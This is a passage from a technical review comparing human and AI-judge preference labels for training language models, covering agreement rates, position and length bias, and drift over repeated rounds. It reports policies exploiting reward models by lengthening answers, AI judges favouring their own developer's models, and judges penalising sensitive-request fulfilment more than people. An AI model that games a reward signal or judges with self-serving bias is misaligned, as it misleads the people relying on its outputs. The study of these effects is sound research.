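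The wording of the judge's instructions also mattered. Lee and colleagues gave the large judge either a one-line instruction or a detailed one that also asked for reasoning before the verdict. The detailed instruction raised agreement with human labels only from 76% to 78%, but evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained with it 59% of the time. Reward model accuracy, the usual check, was higher for the short instruction (78% against 74%), even though that instruction led to the less preferred policy. Changing the AI judge's instruction therefore led to a clearer difference between policies than switching between AI and human labels did. The test included only two policies, so it is hard to know how general this is.

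*RLCD* (2023) found a more extreme mismatch between a reward model trained on AI labels and the policy trained with it. The reward model agreed with people about harmlessness less often than chance would predict, but the policy still became reasonably good at avoiding harm. The paper suggests that the judge's instructions partly rewarded helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness, and that some of the human labels may have been wrong. In either case, the low agreement rate did not predict how the policy would behave.

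### Fresh labels against old ones

Online AI feedback, the live-judge method of Guo and colleagues, produced a much larger gap. They showed human raters summaries from four policies and asked them to pick the best:

| Method | Source of the preferences | What judged the policy's new answers | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | AI judge | The AI judge itself | 58% |
| Offline DPO | Human raters | Nothing | 7% |
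| RLHF | Human raters | Frozen reward model | 6% |
| RLAIF | AI judge | Frozen reward model | 3% |

The remaining 26% were ties. The winning method used AI labels on answers the policy had just written, while both human-labelled methods used labels collected before training. Its advantage could therefore come from the source of the labels, their timing, or both. The table doesn't include a method in which people judged the policy's new answers, so we can't tell from it how live human feedback would compare.

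The other rows suggest that freshness explains more of the gap than the source of the labels. RLHF and RLAIF differ mainly in who supplied the preferences, and raters chose RLHF 6% of the time and RLAIF 3%. Online DPO used the same AI model as judge as RLAIF did, yet raters chose it 58% of the time. The two methods also use different algorithms, but that cannot explain the whole gap. In the test described earlier, online DPO with RLAIF's frozen reward model lost heavily to the live-judge version, though it beat RLAIF. A live judge reads new answers, and no smaller model has to approximate its preferences. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two advantages.

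Freshness was not enough when the judge was weak. Guo and colleagues repeated the online runs on summaries with smaller versions of PaLM 2 as judge, and Google's Gemini Pro compared the resulting policies with the others:

| Size of live judge | Win rate over starting model | Over offline DPO | Over RLAIF | Over RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 82% | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| Small | 87% | 47% | 52% | 64% |
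| Large | 95% | 82% | 82% | 87% |

A policy trained on fresh labels from the smallest judge only matched RLHF with old human labels, and it lost to offline DPO. Human raters put the three much closer together, with average quality scores on a five-point scale of 3.41 for the smallest judge, 3.38 for RLHF and 3.46 for offline DPO. The smallest judge could still improve a larger policy. PaLM 2 Small trained with this judge had a 77% win rate over the starting model on helpfulness, compared with 92% when trained with the large judge.

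A later paper, *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), has the same confound. It compared online DPO using AI labels with offline DPO using existing human labels. When GPT-4-Turbo judged both against a common reference, online DPO scored higher on summaries (78% to 67%), helpfulness (90% to 81%) and harmlessness (84% to 78%). The paper also tested several training algorithms with an AI judge that scored answers from the current policy. On summaries, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm PPO reached 66% and the paper's own method reached 98%. Because the choice of algorithm can matter this much under AI scoring, a comparison of human and AI feedback means little unless both use the same algorithm.

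Preference training works with fresh human labels. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024), people labelled about 11,000 pairs of answers that a 7-billion-parameter model had written itself. One round of DPO on those labels produced a policy that beat the starting model 64 to 36 in a side-by-side evaluation. This experiment supplies one round of the row missing from the table above, but no AI judge labelled the same pairs, so the result doesn't show which source of labels is better.

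### A strong judge and a weak start

Most of the win rates so far measure improvement over a starting model, so they depend on how good that model was. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that this made AI feedback look more powerful than it was. In popular recipes, a model first learned to imitate answers written by GPT-3.5 and then trained on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The second stage brought large gains, but perhaps these came from using GPT-4, and the model could have made them by imitating GPT-4's answers from the start.

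To find out, they trained several open models on the same prompts in three ways. One version of each model imitated GPT-3.5's answers on every prompt. Another imitated GPT-3.5 on a tenth of the prompts and trained with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the rest. A third imitated GPT-4's answers on every prompt and used no preferences. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 test instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model.

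AI feedback typically added more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4 did at least as well as AI feedback for every model tested. Training on GPT-4's preferences added little or nothing for models that had already been trained to imitate GPT-4. The pattern was the same when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4.

The preference-trained models did no better than the imitators, even though the evaluation should have favored them: the same GPT-4, with the same instructions, had supplied their training labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same human raters who trained it, because the model can learn their quirks.

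Sharma and colleagues suggest that the policy never wrote answers good enough for the judge to reward. They illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible answers, in which the teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher gives a higher average reward than learning from preferences over the student's own answers, even though the preference labels follow the true reward. A small enough $\beta$ could in principle shift the student towards its rare excellent answers, but those answers are seldom in the data, and the fitted reward is unreliable where there is no data.

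They warn against applying their result to human feedback. People write demonstrations of uneven quality, especially at scale, and may prefer answers more detailed than any they would write themselves. Training on their preferences can then teach a model things that imitating their demonstrations can't. The summaries in Lee and colleagues' experiment fit this explanation. Their starting model had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, and evaluators preferred the AI-trained and human-trained policies' summaries to the Reddit users' 79% and 80% of the time, respectively. If almost any sensible judge could have improved on that starting model, the similar gains from human and AI labels show that both judges recognised poor summaries, but are weaker evidence that they would agree on good ones.

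Still, the judge does not always need to be stronger than the policy. Lee and colleagues used the same checkpoint as both the initial helpfulness policy and the judge, and human evaluators confirmed that the policy improved. The two findings are compatible if a model can recognise the better of several answers even when it only sometimes writes one that good. Sharma and colleagues did not test a judge of the policy's own strength.

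### Changing only the labels since 2024

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler test, which trained policies with DPO on existing datasets and changed only the source of the preference labels. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the policy's win rate was 49.2% with AI labels and 55.7% with human labels. On Reddit summaries, it was 56.4% with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, 59.2% with labels from the larger GPT-4o and 60.2% with human labels.

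Human labels gave better results each time, though on summaries the stronger judge was only a point behind. These results are less favourable to AI feedback than the ties Lee and colleagues found, even though GPT-4o is a newer judge than PaLM 2. The algorithm may partly explain the difference, because offline DPO learns directly from each label, whereas a reward model might average out some errors before the policy learns from it. Xu and colleagues also found that the AI's mistakes clustered in particular kinds of pairs, and that having people correct only the labels most likely to be wrong matched full human labelling.

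*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) suggests that the choice of loss can change which labels produce the better policy. Its labels came from a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, rather than from an AI judge that reads the answers as text. People compared policies trained on the probe's labels with policies trained on 50,000 original labels from the same Anthropic data. They preferred the policies trained on the original labels when the loss was DPO, but those trained on the probe's labels when it was IPO, a related loss.

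DPO and IPO respond differently to wrong labels, which bears on the earlier point about consistent judges. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser widens, so a wrong label can keep pushing the policy in the wrong direction. IPO aims for a gap of fixed size, which limits the damage from any one label. The paper describes DPO as the method most sensitive to label noise. However, the human evaluation was small, and beating the original labels under one loss is not evidence that the probe captured people's preferences more accurately than those labels did.

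Both experiments used pairs that existed before training began. This removes the freshness confound, but it also removes the feedback loop, because neither judge's choices affect which answers it sees next. Many comparisons of whole datasets have a further problem because, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) points out, preference datasets can differ in who wrote the answers as well as who ranked them. A policy trained on an AI-made dataset may do better because a stronger model wrote the answers, regardless of who ranked them.

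### Code, mathematics and images

Experiments outside ordinary conversation mostly address related questions. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter Chinese and English model with GPT-3.5 as the judge. They evaluated it on 240 Chinese prompts in 12 categories, including code, mathematics and classification. They did not train a version on human labels, but they asked human evaluators which of two answers was better and whether each answer was satisfactory on its own.

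Midway through training, the policy won 58% of comparisons with the starting model, but its share of satisfactory answers had fallen from 62.9% (151 answers) to 58.3% (140). This drop is small, but the count fell further, to 131, at a later checkpoint. The average score on four automatic benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code also fell, from 47 to 39 by step 360.

Li and colleagues examined individual cases and found that most of the winning answers had already been satisfactory and had gained detail and a better style. In other answers, the extra detail introduced errors. On code and mathematics, the policy won 62.5% and 57.5% of comparisons without producing any more satisfactory answers than before. The judge's labels help explain this, because they matched human labels on 78% of open-ended questions but only 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, the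 last no better than guessing.

A policy trained on human labels might have had the same problem, since human evaluators also favoured the more detailed answers. For summaries and helpfulness, Lee and colleagues asked their evaluators only to rank answers, so a loss of correctness in either policy could have gone unnoticed. They advise against extending their results to medicine, law or employment, where they would treat labels from trained experts as the gold standard.

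Work on image generation often uses both human labels and automatic evaluators. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) trains models on about 900,000 image pairs ranked by people, then scores the trained models with several reward models. A standard DPO model beat its starting model on 73% of prompts according to one scorer and 51% according to another that rates aesthetics. The gap shows how much the same model's win rate can depend on the evaluator, but neither figure compares human with AI labels.

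### How the evaluator's question changes the winner

The same holds for text, even when the evaluators are people. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had GPT-3.5 label answers both by scoring each from 1 to 7 and by picking the better of two. They trained a reward model on each kind of label and used it to select the best of several answers from the same language model. When human evaluators compared answers in pairs, the system trained on pairwise choices beat the base model by 11.2 percentage points and the system trained on scores beat it by 5.3. When human evaluators gave scores instead, the system trained on scores beat the base model by 5 points and the system trained on pairwise choices beat it by 4.

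Comparisons of human and AI feedback can also mislead if one judge gives scores and the other picks winners. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiment by using pairwise labels from both judges. Their direct-scoring runs and the method of He and colleagues did not avoid it, so some of their advantage over pairwise feedback could come from the form of the question.

Rules about ties also make win rates hard to compare across studies. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had AI and human evaluators compare one trained policy with its starting model. By majority vote, four AI judges preferred the trained policy 63% of the time and people preferred it 51% of the time. But people declared far more ties, and when ties were excluded, the trained policy won 83% of the AI verdicts and 85% of the human ones. Lee and colleagues did not allow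 ties, whereas Guo and colleagues did, so a 58% win rate in one experiment can't be compared directly with a 71% win rate in the other.

### Repeated rounds

None of these experiments runs matched rounds of training with human and AI judges, in which each policy keeps writing new answers for its own judge to label. Guo and colleagues ran this loop with an AI judge but not with human raters. In Lee and colleagues' main comparison and Xu and colleagues' DPO comparison, all the labels were for answers written before training. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether small differences between judges grow or fade as the loop continues.

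A matched experiment would be expensive but feasible. People labelled 11,000 pairs in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*. Five rounds of that size would need 55,000 human labels, which would cost $55,000 at one dollar each, the low end of the prices Lambert gives, or $550,000 at ten dollars each. The AI labels would cost a few hundred dollars at most.

With re-anchoring, the rounds could also help distinguish a noisy judge from a strongly biased one, but only if the experimenter measured which answers each policy writes. Win rates would barely reflect the difference. Even if one policy always wrote A and the other always wrote B, human evaluators would prefer the first only 55% of the time.

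## Where AI judges and human raters disagree

A more direct way to compare raters is to compare their labels before any training. A person and an AI judge each choose between the same two answers, and the agreement rate is the share of answer pairs on which they make the same choice. The rate means little alone, because people also disagree with each other. A judge that agrees with people 70% of the time is poor if two people agree 90% of the time, but about as good as possible if they agree only 70% of the time.

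*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison. Six models answered the 80 two-part questions in the MT-Bench test, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and voted on which was better, if either. GPT-4 agreed with a human vote 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures exclude ties, including cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. With ties included, the rates fall to 66% and 63%.

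Some agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, including leading models from early 2026, in *Reliability without Validity*. Agreement without ties was 79–85%, about the same as in 2023, but kappa was only 0.38–0.51. They attribute the difference to chance, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 85% agreement on a choice between two answers gives a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties. Zheng and colleagues found 66% agreement with ties included, which gives a kappa of 0.49 if chance agreement is a third. Their 63% agreement between pairs of humans gives about 0.45. On this test, judges agree with people roughly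 as well as people agree with each other, and newer models have hardly changed that.

### Newer comparisons

Results differ on other tasks. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where raters decided whether an answer broke a stated rule, the AI judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, close to the 88.9% rate at which people agreed with each other. The gap was larger in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), where GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.48 and GPT-5.5 reached 0.59, against a human ceiling of 0.72.

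A judge can also agree with one person much more than with another. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and two graduate students scored answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 gave the same score as one student 80% of the time and as the other 62%, while the students matched each other 56% of the time. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns that comparing a judge with a majority vote also makes the judge look better, because the majority vote removes some of the noise that lowers agreement between individuals.

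Agreement is much lower with ordinary users. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five judges 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The median kappa was 0.22. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest judge, reached 0.20, and the cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest kappa at 0.30. The judges could declare ties, but the voters in this sample all picked a winner, which lowers kappa. Each pair also had only one human vote, so it is unknown how often a second voter would have agreed with the first.

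Averaging many votes removes most of the noise in individual votes. Han and Kim found that, across 23 pairs of systems with a clear human favourite, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each picked the favourite in 22, despite their low agreement on single votes. Opus 5.5 reached a clear result for only 17 pairs and matched people on 15, so some of its disagreement with voters must be systematic.

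### Preferences that judges share

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026), three AI judges matched people 68–70.5% of the time and each other about 82% of the time. If AI judges disagreed with people only through independent mistakes, two judges that each matched people 70% of the time would match each other only 58% of the time.

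People have consistent preferences that off-the-shelf AI judges don't share, and adding more judges doesn't fix this. Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, trained a reward model on millions of votes and reports that it predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight AI judges was less accurate than one 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences. Careless human voting could also make judges agree with each other and disagree with people, since good judges would all reject a answer that a person wrongly picked. But no model can learn to predict pure noise, so carelessness alone doesn't explain why models trained on human preferences predict them better than the judges do.

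### Finding the differences without guessing them first

Most research on AI judges tests for biases that researchers already suspect. Wedgwood and colleagues used an algorithm to look for unknown ones. They combined three collections of human preferences (Community Alignment, LMArena 100k and PRISM) and removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, which left 27,734 pairs of responses. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash then picked a winner in each pair.

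The researchers used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its content, then subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, on these differences. It learned 32 features, each a way in which two answers can differ, such as complying with a request or refusing it. GPT-5.1 described each feature from the five pairs where it was strongest, and a smaller model checked the description against 100 other pairs. Eighteen descriptions passed. For each of these 18 features, the researchers controlled for length and estimated how much an answer's chance of winning changes between having the feature while its rival has the opposite and the reverse. They made separate estimates for people and for each judge.

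Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewarded answers for fulfilling potentially sensitive requests about four percentage points less than people did, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were close to people. For requests that the feature's description calls inappropriate or harmful, Claude and GPT-5.1 rewarded fulfillment about six points less than people did. Claude was the only rater to mark answers down for expressing a personal stance without a disclaimer about being an AI.

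Outside of safety, all three judges favoured answers built on concrete structures and measurable processes, whereas people leaned toward flexibility and accepting uncertainty. Both the judges and people preferred answers that framed a situation in terms of emotions and empathy over answers that framed it as a chance for personal growth, but the judges' preference was at least seven points stronger.

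These small gaps in the labels can lead to large differences after training. Under the Bradley-Terry model, six points on this measure correspond to a difference in reward of at least 0.12. At $\beta = 0.1$, that changes the odds at the end point by a factor of at least $e^{1.2} = 3.3$. If nothing else differed, the odds that a policy fulfills these requests would be less than a third as high after training with such a judge as after training with human feedback.

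Wedgwood and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1 on about 10,400 pairs of Reddit comments giving academic or legal advice. It favoured longer, more formal academic advice, while Reddit users preferred shorter, more casual comments. On legal questions, it strongly disfavoured automated replies that pointed to outside resources, although users rated those replies highly. It was also more cautious than users about self-help measures such as surveillance equipment or lawsuits.

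The Reddit results need more caution than the others. GPT-5.1 agreed with users only about 30% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. Reddit users may have applied quite different criteria from GPT-5.1, or some of the labels may be faulty. The pointers to outside resources also came from bots, so GPT-5.1 may have ranked them lower because of the boilerplate rather than the referral.

The 18 readable features also account for only part of the judges' verdicts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the full set of 32 features scored 0.61–0.66 at predicting those verdicts. Features that were harder to put into words scored 0.81–0.84, so much of what drives the verdicts remains undescribed.

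### Tone and storytelling

A judge may reward empathy in personal advice and still dislike emotion elsewhere. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested judges on mathematics and science answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The rewrites changed the verdicts of five judges from 2026 at least as much as those of two older ones. The paper also tested typed decision models, which are cheap judges that return a probability for each option without writing any text. A typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer had the emotional tone. However, people might also mark down a fearful answer to a mathematics question, and the rewriting may have made some answers less clear. The test has no human ratings of the same answers, so it can't show how far the judges differ from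 people.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) paired 60 stories by models trained for step-by-step reasoning with 60 by models without that training. Seven students of English or psychology gave the reasoning models 55.2% of their votes, while an ensemble of AI judges preferred those models in 98.3% of pairs. In the pairs by DeepSeek's models, the reasoning model got 42.9% of the human votes but 95% of the AI verdicts.

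The students agreed with each other only 53.9% of the time, and their overall preferences were within the range that chance could produce. Part of the contrast therefore comes from comparing a consistent judge with readers whose tastes vary. A judge that always picks the higher-scoring story, however small the difference, will look nearly unanimous. Training on the judge's labels would still push a policy steadily toward one kind of story, while the students' labels would barely move it. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, which is one clue to the kind it favors, but sentence length can't explain the DeepSeek result, where it hardly differed.

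### Text written by AI

AI judges may also prefer text because it reads like AI writing. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed language models two advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and one by GPT-4, and asked which product to choose. GPT-4 chose the product with the GPT-4 advertisement 88% of the time. Human research assistants, asked which advertisement they preferred, chose GPT-4's 28% of the time. The gap was smaller for abstracts of scientific papers (77% against 60%), where GPT-4 may have written the better abstracts.

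Models also preferred other models' writing to human writing, so the preference was not just self-preference. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B chose GPT-4's advertisements over human-written ones 95% of the time. But the human sample was small and the models are now old. In online training, the policy writes both answers, so the judge never compares human writing with AI writing. The preference could still affect training if judges comparing two AI answers favour the one that sounds more typical of AI.

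### The order of the answers

Some disagreement comes from the order of the answers rather than their content. Zheng and colleagues asked judges to compare two very similar answers, then to compare them again in the opposite order. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time and the first version of Claude only 24%. When their verdicts were inconsistent, both usually favoured whichever answer came first.

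The best judges now show much less position bias. For the five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the same prompt did, compared with 37 and 21 more for the two older judges. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 still picked the second answer 61% of the time in the concept-discovery study. Small judges, which are attractive for training because they are cheap, can be far worse. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76% of pairs. Repeating the same prompt won't reveal the bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when the order stayed the same, yet had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges they tested.

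Developers usually correct for position bias by having the AI judge compare each pair in both orders. They can average the two results, as Lee and colleagues did, or count a win only if the same answer wins both times and otherwise record a tie. This doubles the cost of labelling.

Position bias is less dangerous in online training than a bias about content. If the two answers are independent samples from the same policy, their order is random, so position bias doesn't consistently favor any kind of answer. If order decides a fifth of a judge's verdicts, about half of those will be wrong, which slows training much as flipping a tenth of the labels at random would.

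Correcting for position bias can expose a judge's bias toward a particular kind of answer. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on pairs designed so that the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges agreed with human labels 48.3% of the time when they saw each pair in one order, but 45.6% when the researchers averaged over both orders, because position bias had partly hidden a bias toward longer answers.

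### What a high average can hide

The same 50 judges had a median agreement of 89% on ordinary pairs. A test set made up mostly of such pairs would give them a good score and provide little information about the pairs they get wrong. Zheng and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in GPT-4, which agreed with people close to 100% of the time when one model was much better than the other and about 70% of the time when the two were close. An online loop mostly produces close pairs, because both answers come from the same model.

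Rare answers also matter more in training than in a test set, because training makes them common if the judge scores them highly. Suppose one answer in a thousand has a trait that people don't care about but the judge overrates by 0.7. Only about one test pair in 500 contains such an answer, so these pairs can lower the agreement rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. But at $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the trait by $e^{7}$, or about 1,100, and over half of the policy's answers end up with it. This could happen with an agreement rate of 85% or even 95%.

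The story judge's good test result did not carry over to newer stories. Its developers had chosen and tuned it on 97 older stories, where its scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with human ratings. Those stories varied widely in quality, and many came from weak models. The judge then gave near-unanimous verdicts on newer stories that readers could hardly tell apart. As a policy improves during training, the answers its judge scores change in the same way.

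### When the judge may be right

Agreement rates count the human label as correct, but human labels are sometimes wrong. When a rater in the MT-Bench experiment disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters found the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%, though a fluent explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong verdict.

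The case for current AI judges is stronger on questions of fact. On 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer about 96% of the time, up from 67% for GPT-4o. A casual voter may not check a calculation or a date. In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that counts factual accuracy alongside votes. If human raters reward confident mistakes, training on their labels rewards them too, and a judge that disagrees with the raters could lead to a better policy.

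Larger Claude models agreed with Arena voters less than cheaper judges did. Han and Kim suggest this may be because the larger models put correctness ahead of presentation, but they did not test that explanation. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also favoured answers from Anthropic's own models more than voters did, which a preference for correctness alone would not obviously explain.

AI judges and human raters sometimes notice the same flaw but disagree about how much it matters. In the drug-discovery evaluation, the judge withheld full marks from four answers because a table lacked one column. In two of those cases, the human rater had noted the same omission and still called the answer complete. The judge had applied the wording of the criteria, while the raters had asked whether the answer was useful in practice. Wedgwood and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers from their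 main dataset, so factual errors are unlikely to explain most of the differences they found there. Those differences are mostly matters of taste, and there is no obvious reason to trust an AI judge over people about what people should like.

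## Length and formatting over rounds of training

Length is the easiest of these differences in taste to track through training, because it can be measured by counting words. Suppose a policy's answers to a prompt average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50, and length is unrelated to their other qualities. Suppose also that raters slightly prefer longer answers, so an answer 100 words longer than its rival wins 55% of the time. Two answers to the same prompt usually differ by less than 100 words, so the longer one wins only about 53% of comparisons.

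Under the Bradley-Terry model, each extra word then adds $c = 0.002$ to an answer's reward. If the lengths follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, reweighting the answers as the end-point formula requires raises the average length by

$$\Delta = \frac{c\,s^2}{\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the average answer grows by 50 words, from 200 to 250. With a fixed reference policy, it settles there. With re-anchoring, the next round starts from 250 words, raters again slightly favour the longer answer, and the average rises to 300. After four rounds it is 400, and almost no rater sees a 200-word answer any more. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast, because real training stops short of each round's exact solution and developers cap the length of answers. Both the speed and the direction of the change depend on $c$. If $c$ were negative but the same size, answers would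 shorten by 50 words per round.

### Length in human-labelled training

Human preferences are enough to start this growth. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models against reward models fitted to three datasets, only one of which had labels from human annotators:

| Dataset | Source of preferences | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens, before and after | Reward gain not due to length |
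|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions) | Human annotators | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack (technical questions) | Website upvotes | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (conversation) | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The last column shows how much the reward rose among answers of similar length, grouped into 20-token bands. On WebGPT it hardly rose within these bands, so almost all of the increase in reward came from writing longer answers.

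WebGPT's labels favoured length least, but its reward model depended on length most, so the reward model must have amplified a weak pattern in the annotators' choices. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, followed length. Having an AI judge read the policy's answers directly removes the need to fit a reward model. It could therefore in principle lengthen answers less than a reward model fitted to human labels would, even if the judge favours length slightly more than people do.

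Removing preference pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often had mixed results. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model, and beat the standard policy in 57% of comparisons. The growth in length was avoidable on Stack, but the WebGPT labels may have contained too little besides length for a reward model of that size to learn.

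Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward. The evaluators were AI models, which may have been biased toward longer answers. But the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, even though these answers were longer than the length-only policy's, so training for length must have changed something else too.

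Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same link between length and reward in a model fitted to Anthropic's human-labelled helpfulness and harmlessness data. To correct for it, they train a small second model alongside the main one, adding noise to the small model's input so that it can learn little beyond length. The small model learns the length preference, and they discard that model before training the policy.

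### Whether AI judges push further

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared the lengths of winning and losing answers in several preference datasets. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, the winners averaged 192 words and the losers 160, a difference of 20%. In GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares models' answers with a fixed set of baseline answers, the winners were 36% longer. But in UltraFeedback, a training dataset that GPT-4 also labelled, they were 13% longer, a smaller difference than in the human votes.

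The datasets contain different answers, which may explain some of the variation. Zhang and colleagues point to another possible reason, the way the answers were judged. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the scores were then averaged, while the other two datasets record overall preferences. If they are right, what the judge is asked to assess matters at least as much as whether the judge is a person.

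The most closely matched comparison, Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiment, gives no sign of a large difference between the policies trained on human and AI labels, since adjusting for length lowered both policies' scores about equally. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on labels from a simple rule based on model size. An AI judge can therefore add length, but that experiment had no human-labelled policy to compare with.

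### What happens over several rounds

Because DPO implies a reward for every answer, a model trained with it can act as its own reward model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used this to run further rounds without an outside judge, re-anchoring after each one. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and those with the highest and lowest implied rewards became the winner and loser.

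In the first round, the winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. The UltraFeedback labels behind the initial model were nearly balanced for length, so most of this gap must have arisen later. Pairing the best and worst of 16 answers contributed to it. If scores follow a bell curve, those two scores are about three times as far apart as the scores of two answers picked at random, and the gap in any trait correlated with score grows in proportion.

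Chen and colleagues then subtracted a per-character penalty from the implied reward, and searched for the penalty that brought the average gap closest to zero. The gap fell from 1,031 characters to −21. In a run on a 7-billion-parameter model using only newly generated pairs, the penalty cut the trained policy's average answer length from 2,570 characters to 2,109. Doubling the penalty cut the average to 876, and the policy's win rate against the baseline fell from 19% to 9%.

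Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, tracked other traits as well as length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then continued for four rounds with 5,000 new prompts in each. One version, Iterative DPO, used labels from a separate reward model, while another, SPA, used the policy's own implied rewards.

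| Policy | Average answer, in characters |
|---|---|
| After initial DPO | 1,409 |
| Iterative DPO, one round | 1,418 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 1,709 |
| SPA, four rounds | 2,412 |

Iterative DPO's answers grew by an average of only nine characters in the first round, which would suggest that length was under control, but after four rounds they were 21% longer than at the start. SPA's were 71% longer, although its penalty for moving away from the reference policy was ten times as strong ($\beta = 0.1$ against 0.01). Length corrections did little. After four rounds, a penalty on the reward reduced Iterative DPO's average length only to 1,689 characters, and a length term in the DPO loss reduced it to 1,613.

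To measure other kinds of drift, Kim and colleagues listed 25 features in five areas: style, tone, harmlessness, informativeness and the background knowledge an answer assumes. GPT-4o named the most prominent feature of each answer in each area. Under both Iterative DPO and SPA, the mix of features moved further from the initial model's over the rounds. The policies' implied preferences also matched human labels less often on tests of harmlessness and honesty.

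Their remedy keeps the mix of deciding features fixed. GPT-4o infers which features decided each original preference, a classifier predicts suitable features for new prompts, and an adjustment makes the overall shares match the original data. Each prompt then comes with instructions describing its features. The adjustment is necessary because the classifier over-predicts common features. Depth was the deciding feature of informativeness in 65% of the original pairs, but the classifier assigned it to 82% of a new set of prompts, and the adjustment brought that down to 61%.

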